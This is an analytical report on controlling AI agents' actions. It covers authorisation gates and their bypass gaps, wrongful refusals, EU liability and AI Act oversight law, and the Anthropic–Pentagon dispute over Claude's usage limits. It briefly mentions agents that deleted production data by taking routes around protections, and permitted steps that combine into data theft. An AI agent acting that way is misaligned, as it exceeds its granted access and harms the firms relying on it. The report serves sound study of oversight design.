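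Before this step, Faramesh translates the request into a standard form, so that "deploy payments to prod" and "release payments to production" produce the same record. Otherwise, a rule written for the first wording would miss the second. Faramesh then computes a short digital fingerprint from the record. If the gate permits the action, it issues a signed permit that is valid only for that fingerprint, policy version and system state. Tools reject any action without a matching permit.

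Fatmi says the design guarantees that no action bypasses the gate, that identical inputs always produce identical decisions, and that if something breaks, the gate refuses or delays the action and never permits it. An auditor can also rerun an old decision under the old policy or a new one. But these guarantees assume that the translator, the decision software and the log all work correctly, and that every tool obeys the gate. Assuming that every tool obeys the gate is close to assuming that no action bypasses it, which is the first guarantee. The gate will also apply a bad rule as consistently as a good one.

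Fatmi tested a prototype on one Apple computer. Half of the decisions took under 2.3 milliseconds, and 95 per cent took under 9.7. In 10,000 trials, the translator gave equivalent requests the same fingerprint every time. The gate refused or deferred all 200 actions that arrived during simulated breakdowns. All 10,000 attempts to call a tool directly failed.

The coverage figure is hard to reconcile with these results. Fatmi defines "coverage" as the share of attempts that did not end in an action without a valid permit, and reports 99.93 per cent in normal operation. Taken literally, this means that about seven in every 10,000 attempts ended in an unpermitted action. The paper attributes the shortfall to faults and malformed requests introduced deliberately in the test, so the measure may have counted some blocked attempts as actions. Anyone relying on a guarantee that nothing bypasses the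 gate would need to know whether it did.

Speed would not matter for supplier payments. But a single copy of the prototype handled 130 actions a second, less than a tenth of the rate at which Knight Capital's router made unwanted trades. A broker would need a faster gate or many copies that share a running total.

### When the gate cannot tell

Sometimes a gate cannot determine whether an agent has authority, perhaps because the approvals register is offline. In May, Fernandez proposed treating this as a separate result. Under this approach, called Reconstructive Authority, a system works out the agent's authority from current facts each time the agent tries to act, and never relies on an earlier approval.

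For an action *a*, let *D*(*a*) be the set of facts that the decision requires, and *O*(*t*) what the system can observe at time *t*. Authority is "constructible" when three conditions hold:

Constructible(*a*, *O*(*t*)) = Observable and Closed and Consistent

The facts are observable if the uncertainty about each one is no higher than a set threshold. They are closed if none of them depends on something still unresolved, and consistent if they violate none of the system's fixed rules. The gate returns HALT if authority is not constructible. If it is constructible, the gate returns EXECUTE when the answer is yes and DENY when the answer is no.

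Fernandez gives an example with three facts: the account's status, a transaction limit and a risk indicator. The uncertainty threshold is 0.2. If the risk indicator's uncertainty is 0.1 and the other facts are in order, the transfer goes ahead. If the transfer exceeds the limit, the gate denies it. If the risk indicator's uncertainty is 0.35, the gate halts, looks for better information and tries again.

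This separation is useful because an agent that is refused with DENY should give up or ask for more authority, whereas HALT means that information is missing and someone should repair the register. Faramesh can also suspend an action with DEFER, but its gate may return either DEFER or DENY when information is missing, so the result does not reliably show whether the problem is a refusal or missing information.

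Fernandez uses two theorems to argue that a system acting on old or incomplete information cannot rule out acting without authority, and two more to set out what this design guarantees. Under the safety theorem, the system executes an action only if authority is constructible and the answer is yes. This follows almost directly from the design, since the program contains no other path to execution. The guarantee holds only if the system joins the decision and the action into one indivisible step, and it does not cover wrong facts or important facts missing from the list of required ones.

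Under the liveness theorem, a halted system eventually reaches a decision if the missing facts become observable, the checks finish in finite time, and conditions stay stable long enough to complete them. That decision may be DENY, although the paper's summary states that execution resumes. If a fact never becomes available, the system can stay halted forever.

Fernandez also criticises systems that act when the risk is low enough, arguing that tolerable uncertainty is not authority. Yet the threshold of 0.2 also allows some uncertainty. If the scores are chances of error, three independent facts at the threshold will all be correct only about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51). The paper does not define the scores as probabilities, so this is only one reading, but a user would need to know what the scores mean before trusting the gate with money.

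The paper reports no experiments and leaves tests in real deployments to future work.

### When the evidence stops applying

An agent's authority may also need to shrink even when nobody has revoked it. A company might let an agent trade on its own because it performed well in tests, all run in calm markets. If the market then crashes, the test results are still accurate, but they are no longer much of a reason to let the agent trade alone.

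In November, Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, built a gate around this distinction between evidence that is valid and evidence that applies. A person or organisation first sets a ceiling on the agent's authority. The authority in force at time *t* is then

*A*(*t*) = *F*(ceiling, current state, applicable evidence, supported claims, policy)

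with the condition that *A*(*t*) is never more permissive than the ceiling in any respect. A supported claim is a conclusion that the applicable evidence justifies, such as "this agent trades safely without supervision". The policy determines how much authority each claim earns.

The system also keeps a counter, called the "epoch", which goes up by one whenever the authority in force changes. Each approved action carries the epoch in which it was approved, and the gate rejects the action if the epoch has changed since.

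Shajari tested a prototype with a trading agent and a simulated broker. The ceiling was $30,000 per order, and in a normal market the policy allowed live orders of up to $10,000. When the simulated market entered conditions that the agent's tests had not covered, the limit fell to $1,000 and the agent could only propose practice trades. The agent regained its earlier authority when the market returned to normal. In another test, an order from epoch 1 arrived in epoch 2, and the gate rejected it before it reached the broker. Changing a dashboard's colour theme did not change the epoch, as intended.

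One experiment applied two policies to the same evidence. The cautious policy cut the limit to $1,000 and stopped live trading, while the tolerant one allowed live orders of up to $5,000. Somebody still has to decide how much risk to accept, because the evidence only shows how far the tests support the agent.

The design is meant to guarantee that no action takes effect under outdated authority. It assumes that every action passes through the gate, that the system has noticed every relevant change, and that nothing can change between the final check and the action. The last assumption fails with an outside broker that does not track epochs, because the authority for an order can become outdated after the check but before the broker accepts the order. Checking again just before sending the order narrows this gap, but to close it, the broker would have to compare the epoch in the same step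 as accepting the order. Shajari neither proves the guarantee nor tests it with a real broker.

All 48 trading tests passed, but Shajari designed both the system and the tests, and fed each change directly into the gate. The tests therefore do not show how quickly a monitor would detect a real market crash. Comparing two epochs took 0.08 microseconds, but that figure comes from a different configuration and excludes delays from networks, databases and the broker.

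### How the three designs would handle the payment

The differences matter for the $8,000 payment. Suppose that the agent's standing limit is $10,000 per payment, and that the gate approved this payment at 9:00 before it went into the queue. Under the three sets of definitions, the attempt at 9:10 would end as follows:

| What happened by 9:10 | Faramesh | Reconstructive Authority | Assurance-conditioned authorisation |
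|---|---|---|---|
| The manager withdrew approval for this payment | Rejects the old permit, because the state has changed | DENY | Refuses in the full design, but the prototype lacks the necessary check |
| The manager cut the agent's limit to $5,000 | Rejects the old permit | DENY | Refuses, because the epoch has changed |
| The approvals register went offline | DENY or DEFER | HALT, then tries again | Refuses, or requires a fresh authorisation |
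| The manager changed her mind but told nobody | Pays | Pays | Pays |

The weakness in the first row arises because withdrawing one approval does not change the agent's general authority, so the epoch stays the same. Shajari discusses an almost identical case, an $8,000 order that loses its compliance clearance, and adds a second counter for such changes, but the prototype does not implement this counter.

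There is no field evidence for any of the three proposals, so nobody yet knows how many harmful actions these gates would stop in ordinary use, or how many useful ones they would block. Fatmi and Shajari tested prototypes under conditions they chose themselves, and Fernandez ran no tests.

The general approach is better supported than the particular designs, because cash machines, databases and brokers have long refused unauthorised requests. Shajari acknowledges this and lists many earlier systems that check permission again while an action is under way. Fatmi goes too far in presenting the gate as something existing access control cannot supply, since an ordinary database permission would have stopped Replit's agent.

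### Harm from permitted steps

A gate that checks one action at a time can miss the harm that permitted actions cause together, a problem Oktenli warned about in weapons. When the actions are all payments, the gate can block them by keeping a running total of the kind Knight Capital lacked.

Totals do not help when the steps are of different kinds. Suppose an agent has one permission to read customer records and another to email suppliers. Each is reasonable, but together they let the agent send customers' data to a supplier. Bucci and colleagues say systems need a way to evaluate all of an agent's active permissions together. A company could, for example, require approval for any outside email after the agent has opened customer records.

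Somebody has to identify each dangerous combination of permissions in advance, and the number of combinations grows quickly. An agent with 50 permissions has 1,225 possible pairs and many more sets of three or four. An agent with only the five permissions its current task requires has ten pairs, which a person could review in an afternoon. Narrow permissions therefore make combinations easier to review, as well as limiting each single action. They do not solve the problem of several agents whose permitted actions combine into harm, which Shajari leaves to future work.

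### Actions that do not pass through the gate

A check cannot stop an action that bypasses it. Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *AuthorityLens*, examined three coding agents in 13 configurations. They listed 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the agent's own folder, and worked out which ones each configuration made possible. One of the agents, OpenCode, has a planning mode that restricts file editing, but this mode and the ordinary mode could both reach the same 537 outcomes without the user's participation.

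Restrictions can work, though. Another agent, Gemini CLI, could reach only 76 of the outcomes in its planning mode, compared with 552 in its other modes. A company should therefore test whether the outcome it fears is still possible under a given setting, because it cannot rely on the setting's name.

A check usually works better at the resource it protects than at the agent. If the database itself blocks the deletion of live records, the protection applies whichever tool the agent uses to send the command. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions failed to protect PocketOS because it covered the website but not the route the agent took. However, a company must protect each database, account and server separately, including those that other firms run.

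### Rules that miss cases

Most gates can only allow or forbid an action. Joshi and colleagues point out that an organisation's rules may also impose a duty, waive that duty in special circumstances, or take precedence over another rule. Their prototype can express all of these. For example, it can forbid agents to export regulated data unless they have a waiver from a named compliance office. It can also apply a rule about health information to a child's cancer record, even if the rule doesn't list that type of record.

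A check before an action cannot verify that an agent will fulfill a duty that comes afterward. Under one proposed rule, for example, an agent may install software only if it then notifies the head of security. The system can set a deadline for the notification and alert somebody if the agent misses it, which adds a small element of accountability after the fact to a system that checks actions in advance.

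Rules can't foresee everything, so the usual approach is to block any action that no rule permits until a person decides whether to allow it. This protects against unforeseen actions, but not against unforeseen circumstances that make a permitted action harmful. A human clerk or a recent AI agent might notice that a supplier's invoice looks odd and hold the payment even though every rule allows it, but that protection would come from their judgement rather than the check.

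Rules can also weaken over time. Joshi and colleagues report a pattern in which financial firms introduce an agent as an adviser and then gradually relax its approval requirements. The agent ends up with the powers of a high-risk system but only the supervision meant for a cautious pilot project, though nobody decided that it should. A gate would enforce each relaxed rule, but its records would at least show when the rules changed, and a firm could require senior approval for any change.

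### The cost of wrongful refusals

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 requests a day, one of which should be refused, and the check wrongly blocks 1 per cent of the others. It will block about 100 legitimate actions for each harmful one. If a reviewer needs five minutes to clear each mistake, the work takes more than eight hours a day. Bucci and colleagues warn that people who face too many approval requests stop the interruptions by granting broad authority, which defeats the purpose of the check. They recommend strict checks for actions with serious consequences and lighter ones for the rest.

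Fatmi's design includes a "shadow mode" in which the gate records its decisions without enforcing them. A company could run a new rule in this mode for a month, count the legitimate actions it would have stopped, and correct it before switching it on. The rule prevents no harm during the trial, so shadow mode suits a change to an existing gate better than the first deployment of a dangerous agent.

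The most serious refusals occur when stopping is itself dangerous. Fernandez writes that in safety-critical systems "halting is always preferable" to acting without constructible authority. That is right for a bank transfer, which can usually wait an hour, but wrong for a robot that is lifting a patient when its network connection fails. Erik P suggests a different response for each type of action:

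- For payments, changes of identity and anything irreversible, the gate refuses when it cannot complete its checks.
- For machinery, it shuts off powerful movements in a safe way and keeps sensors and communications running.
- For minor, reversible actions, it can rely for a short time on the last valid approval.

Bucci and colleagues add that it can be right to let an action proceed without a completed check, as with emergency access, if the designers justified the exception in advance. This improves on using one rule for every action, but someone still has to sort the actions correctly, and some fit more than one category. For example, a payment for a hospital's urgent medicine is both a financial transaction and an emergency.

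### Harms that still need someone to answer for them

*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, July 2026), a paper on China's planned identity system for AI agents, argues that no check that blocks harmful actions in advance can replace attribution, the ability to trace an act to a person or organisation. It compares four approaches to accountability: watching what agents do, giving them public reputations, blocking harmful actions in advance, and tracing actions to a legally responsible party. It reasons that some harms will always remain because no preventive system catches everything, and that the victim of a fraud then needs a defendant. A complete video of an anonymous agent does not identify one, and neither does a system that blocked a thousand other frauds.

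This is correct, since a gate can miss the fraud if it consists of permitted steps, takes a route with no gate, or breaks only a rule that nobody thought to write. But He and colleagues are slightly wrong to say that advance constraints "fail open", meaning that they let actions through when they fail. A gate can refuse everything when it breaks down. The remaining harms come mainly from actions that a working gate allows or never receives.

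Their argument is also about redress rather than prevention. They show that only attribution gives a victim someone to sue, but a gate could still prevent far more harm than any lawsuit does. They accept this and describe the four approaches as complementary.

Attribution requires two links, one from the action to the agent and one from the agent to a person or company. In the Chinese system, an agent provides the first link by proving its identity each time it calls a service that requires accountability. Two government bodies each hold part of the second link. The Ministry of Public Security knows who the person is but not which agent is theirs, and the State Information Center can connect the agent only to a pseudonym. Businesses that deal with the agent learn neither the person's identity nor the pseudonym. To identify the owner, a legal authority has to compel both bodies to hand over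 their information.

The owner's protection depends on institutions rather than mathematics, and He and colleagues acknowledge that a state able to compel both bodies can identify anyone. Some of the authors work for the organisations behind the system. The paper predates the system's launch, which was due in the third quarter of 2026, and presents no results from its use.

A gate can supply much of the same evidence, since it already checks which agent is acting and for whom, and keeps a record. In Erik P's version, each agent's credential names the developer, deployer and operator. If the gate wrongly allows a payment, its log can help a court decide who should bear the loss.

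Someone could register an agent through a "straw principal", a real person who is not the one responsible for it, as He and colleagues acknowledge. If the straw principal has no money, the victim may receive nothing even though the court has a defendant.

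## European liability and oversight law

Liability prevents harm because firms that expect to pay for accidents take precautions to avoid them. A firm that expects to pay little, or to escape a claim altogether, has less reason to take precautions, so a defendant's inability to pay undermines prevention as well as compensation. Economists analysed this effect in the 1980s, and it helps explain how much the European Union's new rules on software and AI can achieve.

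### When the threat of paying works

Suppose an AI system has a 1 per cent chance of causing $100 million of harm this year, and a precaution costing $500,000 would cut that chance to 0.2 per cent. The precaution reduces the expected harm from $1 million to $200,000. A firm that must pay for all the harm it causes therefore expects to save $800,000, so it buys the precaution before anything has gone wrong. No official has to order the precaution or even know that it exists.

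The economist Steven Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, names four things that decide whether liability or regulation is the better way to control a risk. They are who knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue it, and what each system costs to run. A companion paper, Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), puts ability to pay and the chance of a lawsuit into a formula. A firm chooses the spending on care, *x*, that minimises

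*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*)

where *p*(*x*) is the chance of an accident at that level of care, *q* is the chance that someone sues, *h* is the harm and *y* is the firm's assets. The last term is the smaller of *h* and *y*, because a firm can't pay more than it has. For society as a whole, the cost to minimise is *x* + *p*(*x*) × *h*. The two formulas match only if victims always sue and the firm can always pay.

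| Firm | Expected payments without the precaution | Cost of the precaution plus remaining expected payments | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can pay in full, always sued | $1,000,000 | $700,000 | Buys |
| Has $10 million in assets, always sued | $100,000 | $520,000 | Declines |
| Can pay in full, sued half the time | $500,000 | $600,000 | Declines |

The precaution saves the small firm only $80,000 in expected payments, because victims bear any harm above $10 million. It saves the firm in the last row $400,000, which is less than the precaution costs. In this example, the precaution is worth buying for a firm that victims always sue only if the firm has at least $62.5 million in assets, and for a rich firm only if the chance of a lawsuit is at least 62.5 per cent.

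The table is based on strict liability, under which a firm pays whether or not it was careless. Under a negligence rule, a firm that has taken reasonable care owes nothing, so taking care eliminates its expected payments. If the courts regard this precaution as reasonable care, the firm in the last row saves $500,000 and breaks even. The small firm saves only $100,000, so it still declines to take the precaution.

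Insurance could restore the small firm's incentive. An insurer that covered the full $100 million and could verify the precaution would charge a firm about $800,000 less for taking it. But a firm with $10 million has little reason to buy so much cover voluntarily, since most of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on other people. A government would probably have to make the insurance compulsory.

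Liability also fails when a firm underestimates the risk. If the firm in the first row put the chance of an accident at 0.1 per cent, it would expect to save at most $100,000 and would decline, however rich it was. Knight Capital underestimated the risk from its order router in this way.

A regulator that knows more than the firm can correct such a mistake, but regulators usually know less about any particular firm. In Shavell's model, the regulator therefore sets one standard for all firms, based on the average risk. Low-risk firms then spend too much on care, and high-risk firms spend too little. Combining a lower standard with liability is often better, because liability gives riskier firms a reason to do more than the standard requires. Adding liability achieves nothing if it is too weak to make any firm exceed the standard, and the standard is unnecessary if every victim sues and every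 firm can pay. Shavell concludes that activities that pose significant hazards to health or the environment should face direct limits.

Many harms from AI agents have the features that weaken liability. An agent may weaken a diagnostic without anyone noticing, and if thousands of customers each lose as little as Jake Moffatt did, most will not sue. Better records would raise *q* by making harm easier to trace.

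### The revised Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, makes it easier for injured people to sue successfully. It replaces a 1985 directive and applies to products that firms put on the EU market from 9 December 2026. (The original text said "after 9 December", as the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* still does. That left a product launched on 9 December itself under neither directive until a correction in May 2026.)

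The directive treats software as a product, except for free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A claimant has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the product's ability to keep learning after its release and its foreseeable interactions with other products. If a product is meant to prevent damage, courts must also consider its failure to do so, which makes the rule relevant to firms that sell authorisation gates. A later, safer version does not by itself prove that the earlier one was defective, so a manufacturer can fix a product after an accident without admitting that the original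 was defective.

The directive does not require manufacturers to build in an authorisation gate. But a court could decide that people are entitled to expect one in, say, a care robot that can reach medicines. A manufacturer that had left the gate out would then have to pay for any resulting injury.

Suppose such a robot gives a resident the wrong medicine. The manufacturer holds most of the evidence, so the resident could not easily prove a defect by herself. Once she has presented enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court must order the manufacturer to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, within what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect any trade secrets. The court can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in a form that is easy to understand. It then presumes that the robot was defective if any of these is true:

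- The manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence.
- The robot breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary or foreseeable use.

If the resident establishes a defect and her injury is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court also presumes that the defect caused the injury. If the case is so complex that proof is excessively difficult, she needs to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court must then presume it. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

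Such rules could change a firm's decision even if they helped only some claimants. If they raised the chance of a successful claim from 50 to 70 per cent, the firm in the last row of the table would save $560,000 and buy the precaution. But a manufacturer has to disclose only evidence "at the defendant's disposal", so one that kept no logs has none to hand over. The presumption for complex cases might still help the claimant.

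Manufacturers also stay responsible for longer. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when it released the product. It loses this defence if the defect came from software or an update under its control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. It keeps a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict it. A company can't establish that defence just by showing that its own engineers did not anticipate the defect.

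### Who falls outside the directive

Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, property damage, or loss of data not used for professional purposes. It also excludes property used exclusively for work. Of the accidents described so far, only the fatal crashes clearly qualify. Hugging Face and PocketOS are companies, Jason Lemkin's database held business records, and Moffatt lost money through bad advice rather than injury or property damage. National contract or negligence law may cover such losses, and the directive does not affect those claims.

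The directive does less about firms that cannot pay. A victim can claim the full amount from any liable firm, including the importer if the manufacturer is outside the EU, so a rich importer may have to pay for a poor manufacturer's mistake. But the directive does not require firms to carry insurance. If every liable firm is insolvent, member states may compensate the victim through a special scheme, but they do not have to. The small firm in the table would probably still decline the precaution.

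Many deployers also fall outside manufacturer liability. A deployer counts as a manufacturer if it develops a system for its own use, or if it substantially modifies someone else's system outside the original manufacturer's control and puts it into service. A hospital that buys an agent and gives it too much access to its drug records may have done neither.

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in September 2022, would have covered claims based on fault, including claims against deployers. It would have let courts order firms to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the system did. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A person harmed by a careless deployer therefore still relies on national law,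 usually without these aids to proof.

### Human oversight under the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, regulates some systems before they cause harm. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use (European Commission, *Article 14*). Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, override its output and stop it safely. The system must also help them stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much.

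None of these requirements apply yet. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, such as screening job applicants, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by the other EU safety laws listed in Annex I.

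A system already on the market when Article 14 starts to apply must comply only if its design later changes significantly, although providers and deployers of systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A company that launches a hiring agent in November 2027 could therefore avoid Article 14 while the design stays much the same. That may not be long, since companies often replace the model inside an agent, and a regulator could treat a new model as a significant change.

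It is also unclear how many agents will count as high-risk. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the Commission's draft guidelines could treat a general-purpose agent as high-risk if its documentation does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. A provider could not avoid the classification merely by having a human supervise the system.

Article 14 and the Product Liability Directive should reinforce each other once both apply. If a provider ignores Article 14 and someone suffers the kind of injury it is meant to prevent, the court will presume that the product was defective. This is close to the combination Shavell recommends, a general standard backed by the threat of liability.

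### A procedure on paper, or evidence for each action

*Article 14 at runtime* (2026), a post on Futurium, a discussion site that the Commission hosts, argues that a written procedure, a dashboard and a named supervisor cannot be enough to satisfy Article 14 for an agent. For example, an agent may be allowed to read, export and delete data. Each action looks harmless in a test, but together they can amount to stealing the data and destroying the original. The post proposes an authorisation gate that would decide on every consequential action and record the reasons. The gate would also report the uncertainty in its risk estimate. A risk score of 0.4 that could lie anywhere between 0.15 and 0.85 calls for more caution than one that could lie between 0.35 and 0.45.

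Remy Wehrung replied on the site that somebody should first have to justify giving the agent all three permissions. He also pointed out that nobody regulates banks by reviewing every employee's keystrokes. Henri Sirkkavaara defended the post, answering that banks do score every transaction and send a small fraction to a human reviewer. He argued that without a record of what the agent did, outsiders have only the deployer's word that the permissions were reasonable.

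Neither requirement follows from Article 14 alone, though both describe what a careful deployer should do. The article requires a check on each decision only for remote biometric identification systems. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, and EU or national law can waive even this for police and border control. Lawmakers could have written a similar rule for all high-risk systems if they had wanted evidence for each action. Article 14 also lets a provider leave the oversight measures to the deployer instead of building them into the system, so a system can comply without an authorisation gate.

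Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to oversee the system "effectively", with measures that match its risks and autonomy, so a written procedure alone is not enough. But a supervisor who is able to intervene may still not be paying attention. An arrangement like Uber's in Tempe could meet much of the article's wording even while the safety driver watched television. Regulators should therefore ask deployers for evidence that their supervisors are supervising, such as how often they intervene and how long they spend on each decision.

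### Duties fixed before the agent acts

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, would move most of the human work to before and after the agent's run. Their example is an agent that handles dozens of messages an hour for a research leader. If she approved each reply, she might as well write them herself. If she only looked at monthly totals, she could miss a serious problem. For instance, over a week the agent might decline one student's request after another because each slot was already taken. Each refusal would be reasonable, but together they would deprive her students of supervision.

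Baum and colleagues want her to write a "normative agenda" before the agent starts. In it, she states what the agent is for, what it may and may not do, which values it should weigh when the rules don't cover a case, and when it must hand a decision back to her. Afterwards she inspects the record, notices that students are losing out, and revises the agenda. Baum and colleagues insist that some mechanism must make the agent follow the agenda, such as training, limits on its tools or a monitor that can stop it. Without such a mechanism, the agenda would be another form of external authority.

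For the dispute on Futurium, this suggests that the system should record every action, but a person should mostly look for patterns across those actions, since nobody can read a million separate justifications.

The agenda also determines what she must answer for later. Suppose she wrote a sensible agenda and inspected the records carefully, but the agent still exposed a colleague's confidential draft in a way nobody could have foreseen. Baum and colleagues say she still owes the colleague an explanation, though she may deserve no blame. They call this "strict moral answerability" and base it on Kiener's argument about the unlucky lorry driver.

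The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people cannot answer for a harm unless they had a chance to respond to the reasons against causing it. Kiener replies that the research leader had that chance earlier, when she could take precautions against leaks in general. That seems right for a familiar kind of harm such as a leak, but it is less convincing when the kind of harm itself was unforeseeable, because she would have had no reason to take precautions against it.

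An explanation does not compensate the colleague, and Baum et al. leave payment to the law. They also limit their account to a single human in charge, and say it would need further work to cover an institution. That is a serious gap, since most deployers of high-risk systems will be companies or public bodies.

The paper's proposal fits Article 14 of the AI Act reasonably well. Providers would have to build systems that people can inspect, correct and stop. Under Article 26, deployers would have to assign competent people to oversight, which could include writing the agenda. According to the paper, if current technology can't support this kind of oversight, nobody should deploy a high-risk agent until it can. The paper leaves open whether deploying one anyway would break Article 14.

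### California's ban on blaming the machine

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, is narrower. It bars companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Air Canada made a similar argument when it claimed that its chatbot was a separate legal entity.

Unlike the Product Liability Directive, AB 316 covers companies that merely use AI and is not limited to injuries and damage to property or private data. But it gives the victim no new right to compensation. She still has to prove her case under existing law, often by showing negligence, and the company can still argue that it did not cause the harm or could not have foreseen it.

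Under AB 316, a company can still argue that another person, such as a human operator, was at fault. The EU directive is stricter, because a manufacturer's liability to the victim does not shrink when a third party also contributed to the damage, although it may shrink if the victim was careless. After a crash like the one in Tempe, a safety driver's inattention would not reduce what the manufacturer of a defective car owed the victim's family, but the victim's decision to cross there might.

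### Evidence from roads, hospitals and public agencies

Nobody can yet say whether the EU rules reduce harm, because the directive has not taken effect and Article 14 will not apply for at least a year. AB 316 is also too recent to judge. The best evidence on liability comes from other fields and is mixed.

In *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (2004), Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia estimated that limiting drivers' liability through no-fault insurance led to more road deaths in US states. This supports the claim that people take more care when they expect to pay for accidents.

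*Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) examines the US military health system, where active-duty service members cannot sue over negligent treatment in military hospitals but their families can. Immunity from lawsuits appeared to cut spending on hospital stays by 5 per cent, with no measurable harm to patients. In that setting, the threat of a lawsuit seems to have led doctors to provide extra treatment that did little to improve safety. An AI company afraid of lawsuits could similarly spend money on warnings and approval forms that protect it in court without preventing accidents.

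In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 such policies and concluded that people generally cannot do what the policies ask of them. He also warned that the policies make flawed algorithms look acceptable. Baum and colleagues, who cite his work, call reactive oversight "empirically fragile" even for systems that make one decision at a time. They acknowledge that companies could treat the agendas and inspections proposed in their own paper as a formality, and they have no data on whether anticipatory oversight works better.

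Some human checks can still be useful. Two people confirming a face match have a specific question to answer and can take their time, unlike a reviewer facing 300 software changes a day. Researchers could test the difference by having supervisors check agents with known faults and counting how many faults they catch under each arrangement.

The Commission must evaluate the Product Liability Directive by 9 December 2030 and report on the costs and benefits of the new rules and the availability of insurance. The directive does not specifically require a count of accidents before and after the rules took effect, which would be the most direct evidence of whether liability had prevented any.

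## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over who sets a model's limits

European law requires companies to keep high-risk systems under human oversight, but it mostly leaves open who should decide what a system may be used for. In 2026 Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, went to court over who should decide this for Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic wanted to keep its bans on the armed forces using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine selects and attacks targets without a person deciding on each attack. The Department wanted to use Claude for every lawful purpose.

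The dispute tests an objection to building authority into machines. Someone has to decide what a built-in limit will be, and building it in doesn't show that they had the right to decide.

### From a contract term to a supply-chain risk

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's usage policy for the Department allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, which its commercial policy restricted, but always contained the two bans. The Department still granted the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

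In autumn 2025 the Department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible, and that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier.

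| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 January | Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, orders "any lawful use" terms in the Department's AI contracts |
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Anthropic three days to accept, or he will designate it a supply-chain risk or compel it to supply Claude without the bans |
| 26 February | Amodei publicly refuses |
| 27 February | President Trump orders every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products; Hegseth announces the designation and tells military contractors to end all business with the company |
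| 3 March | Hegseth signs the formal designation, citing two laws |
| 27 August | The California court rules for Anthropic under one law |
| 25 September | A federal appeals court in Washington rules 2–1 for the Department under the other |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

Hegseth's two threats are hard to reconcile, because the power to compel supply is meant for companies essential to national security, while the designation is meant for companies that endanger it. The day after he signed the designation, his under secretary Emil Michael told Amodei in an email about a draft contract, "I think we are very close here."

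Different courts review the two laws, so Anthropic had to sue twice, and the early orders conflicted. The California court temporarily blocked one designation on 26 March, as Anthropic (2026) notes in its appeal brief, but the appeals court refused to pause the other on 8 April. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals court weighed a financial risk to one company against having judges manage how the military gets AI technology during an active conflict.

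The appeals ruling keeps one designation in force. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted on 20 November that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The court had not yet decided whether to rehear it.

### Why the two courts disagreed

Michael gave the Department's reasons in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or alter its behaviour during an operation, and that the model might contain hidden backdoors. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that press accounts in the court record linked the executive's questioning to the capture of Venezuela's president,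 Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Before the designation, Amodei told the Department that Anthropic did not object to that use.

In California, Judge Rita Lin found little support for the memo. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that the company cannot view, change or shut down a model once the Department is running it. A deployed model stays the same until someone replaces it, and the Department and its cloud providers test each replacement first. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin concluded that the Department was punishing Anthropic for criticising it, although she accepted that the Department may choose whichever supplier it likes.

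The US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit applied a different law, which defines the risk more broadly.

| | California court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Risk that the law covers | Sabotage or subversion by "an adversary" | Sabotage or manipulation by "any person" |
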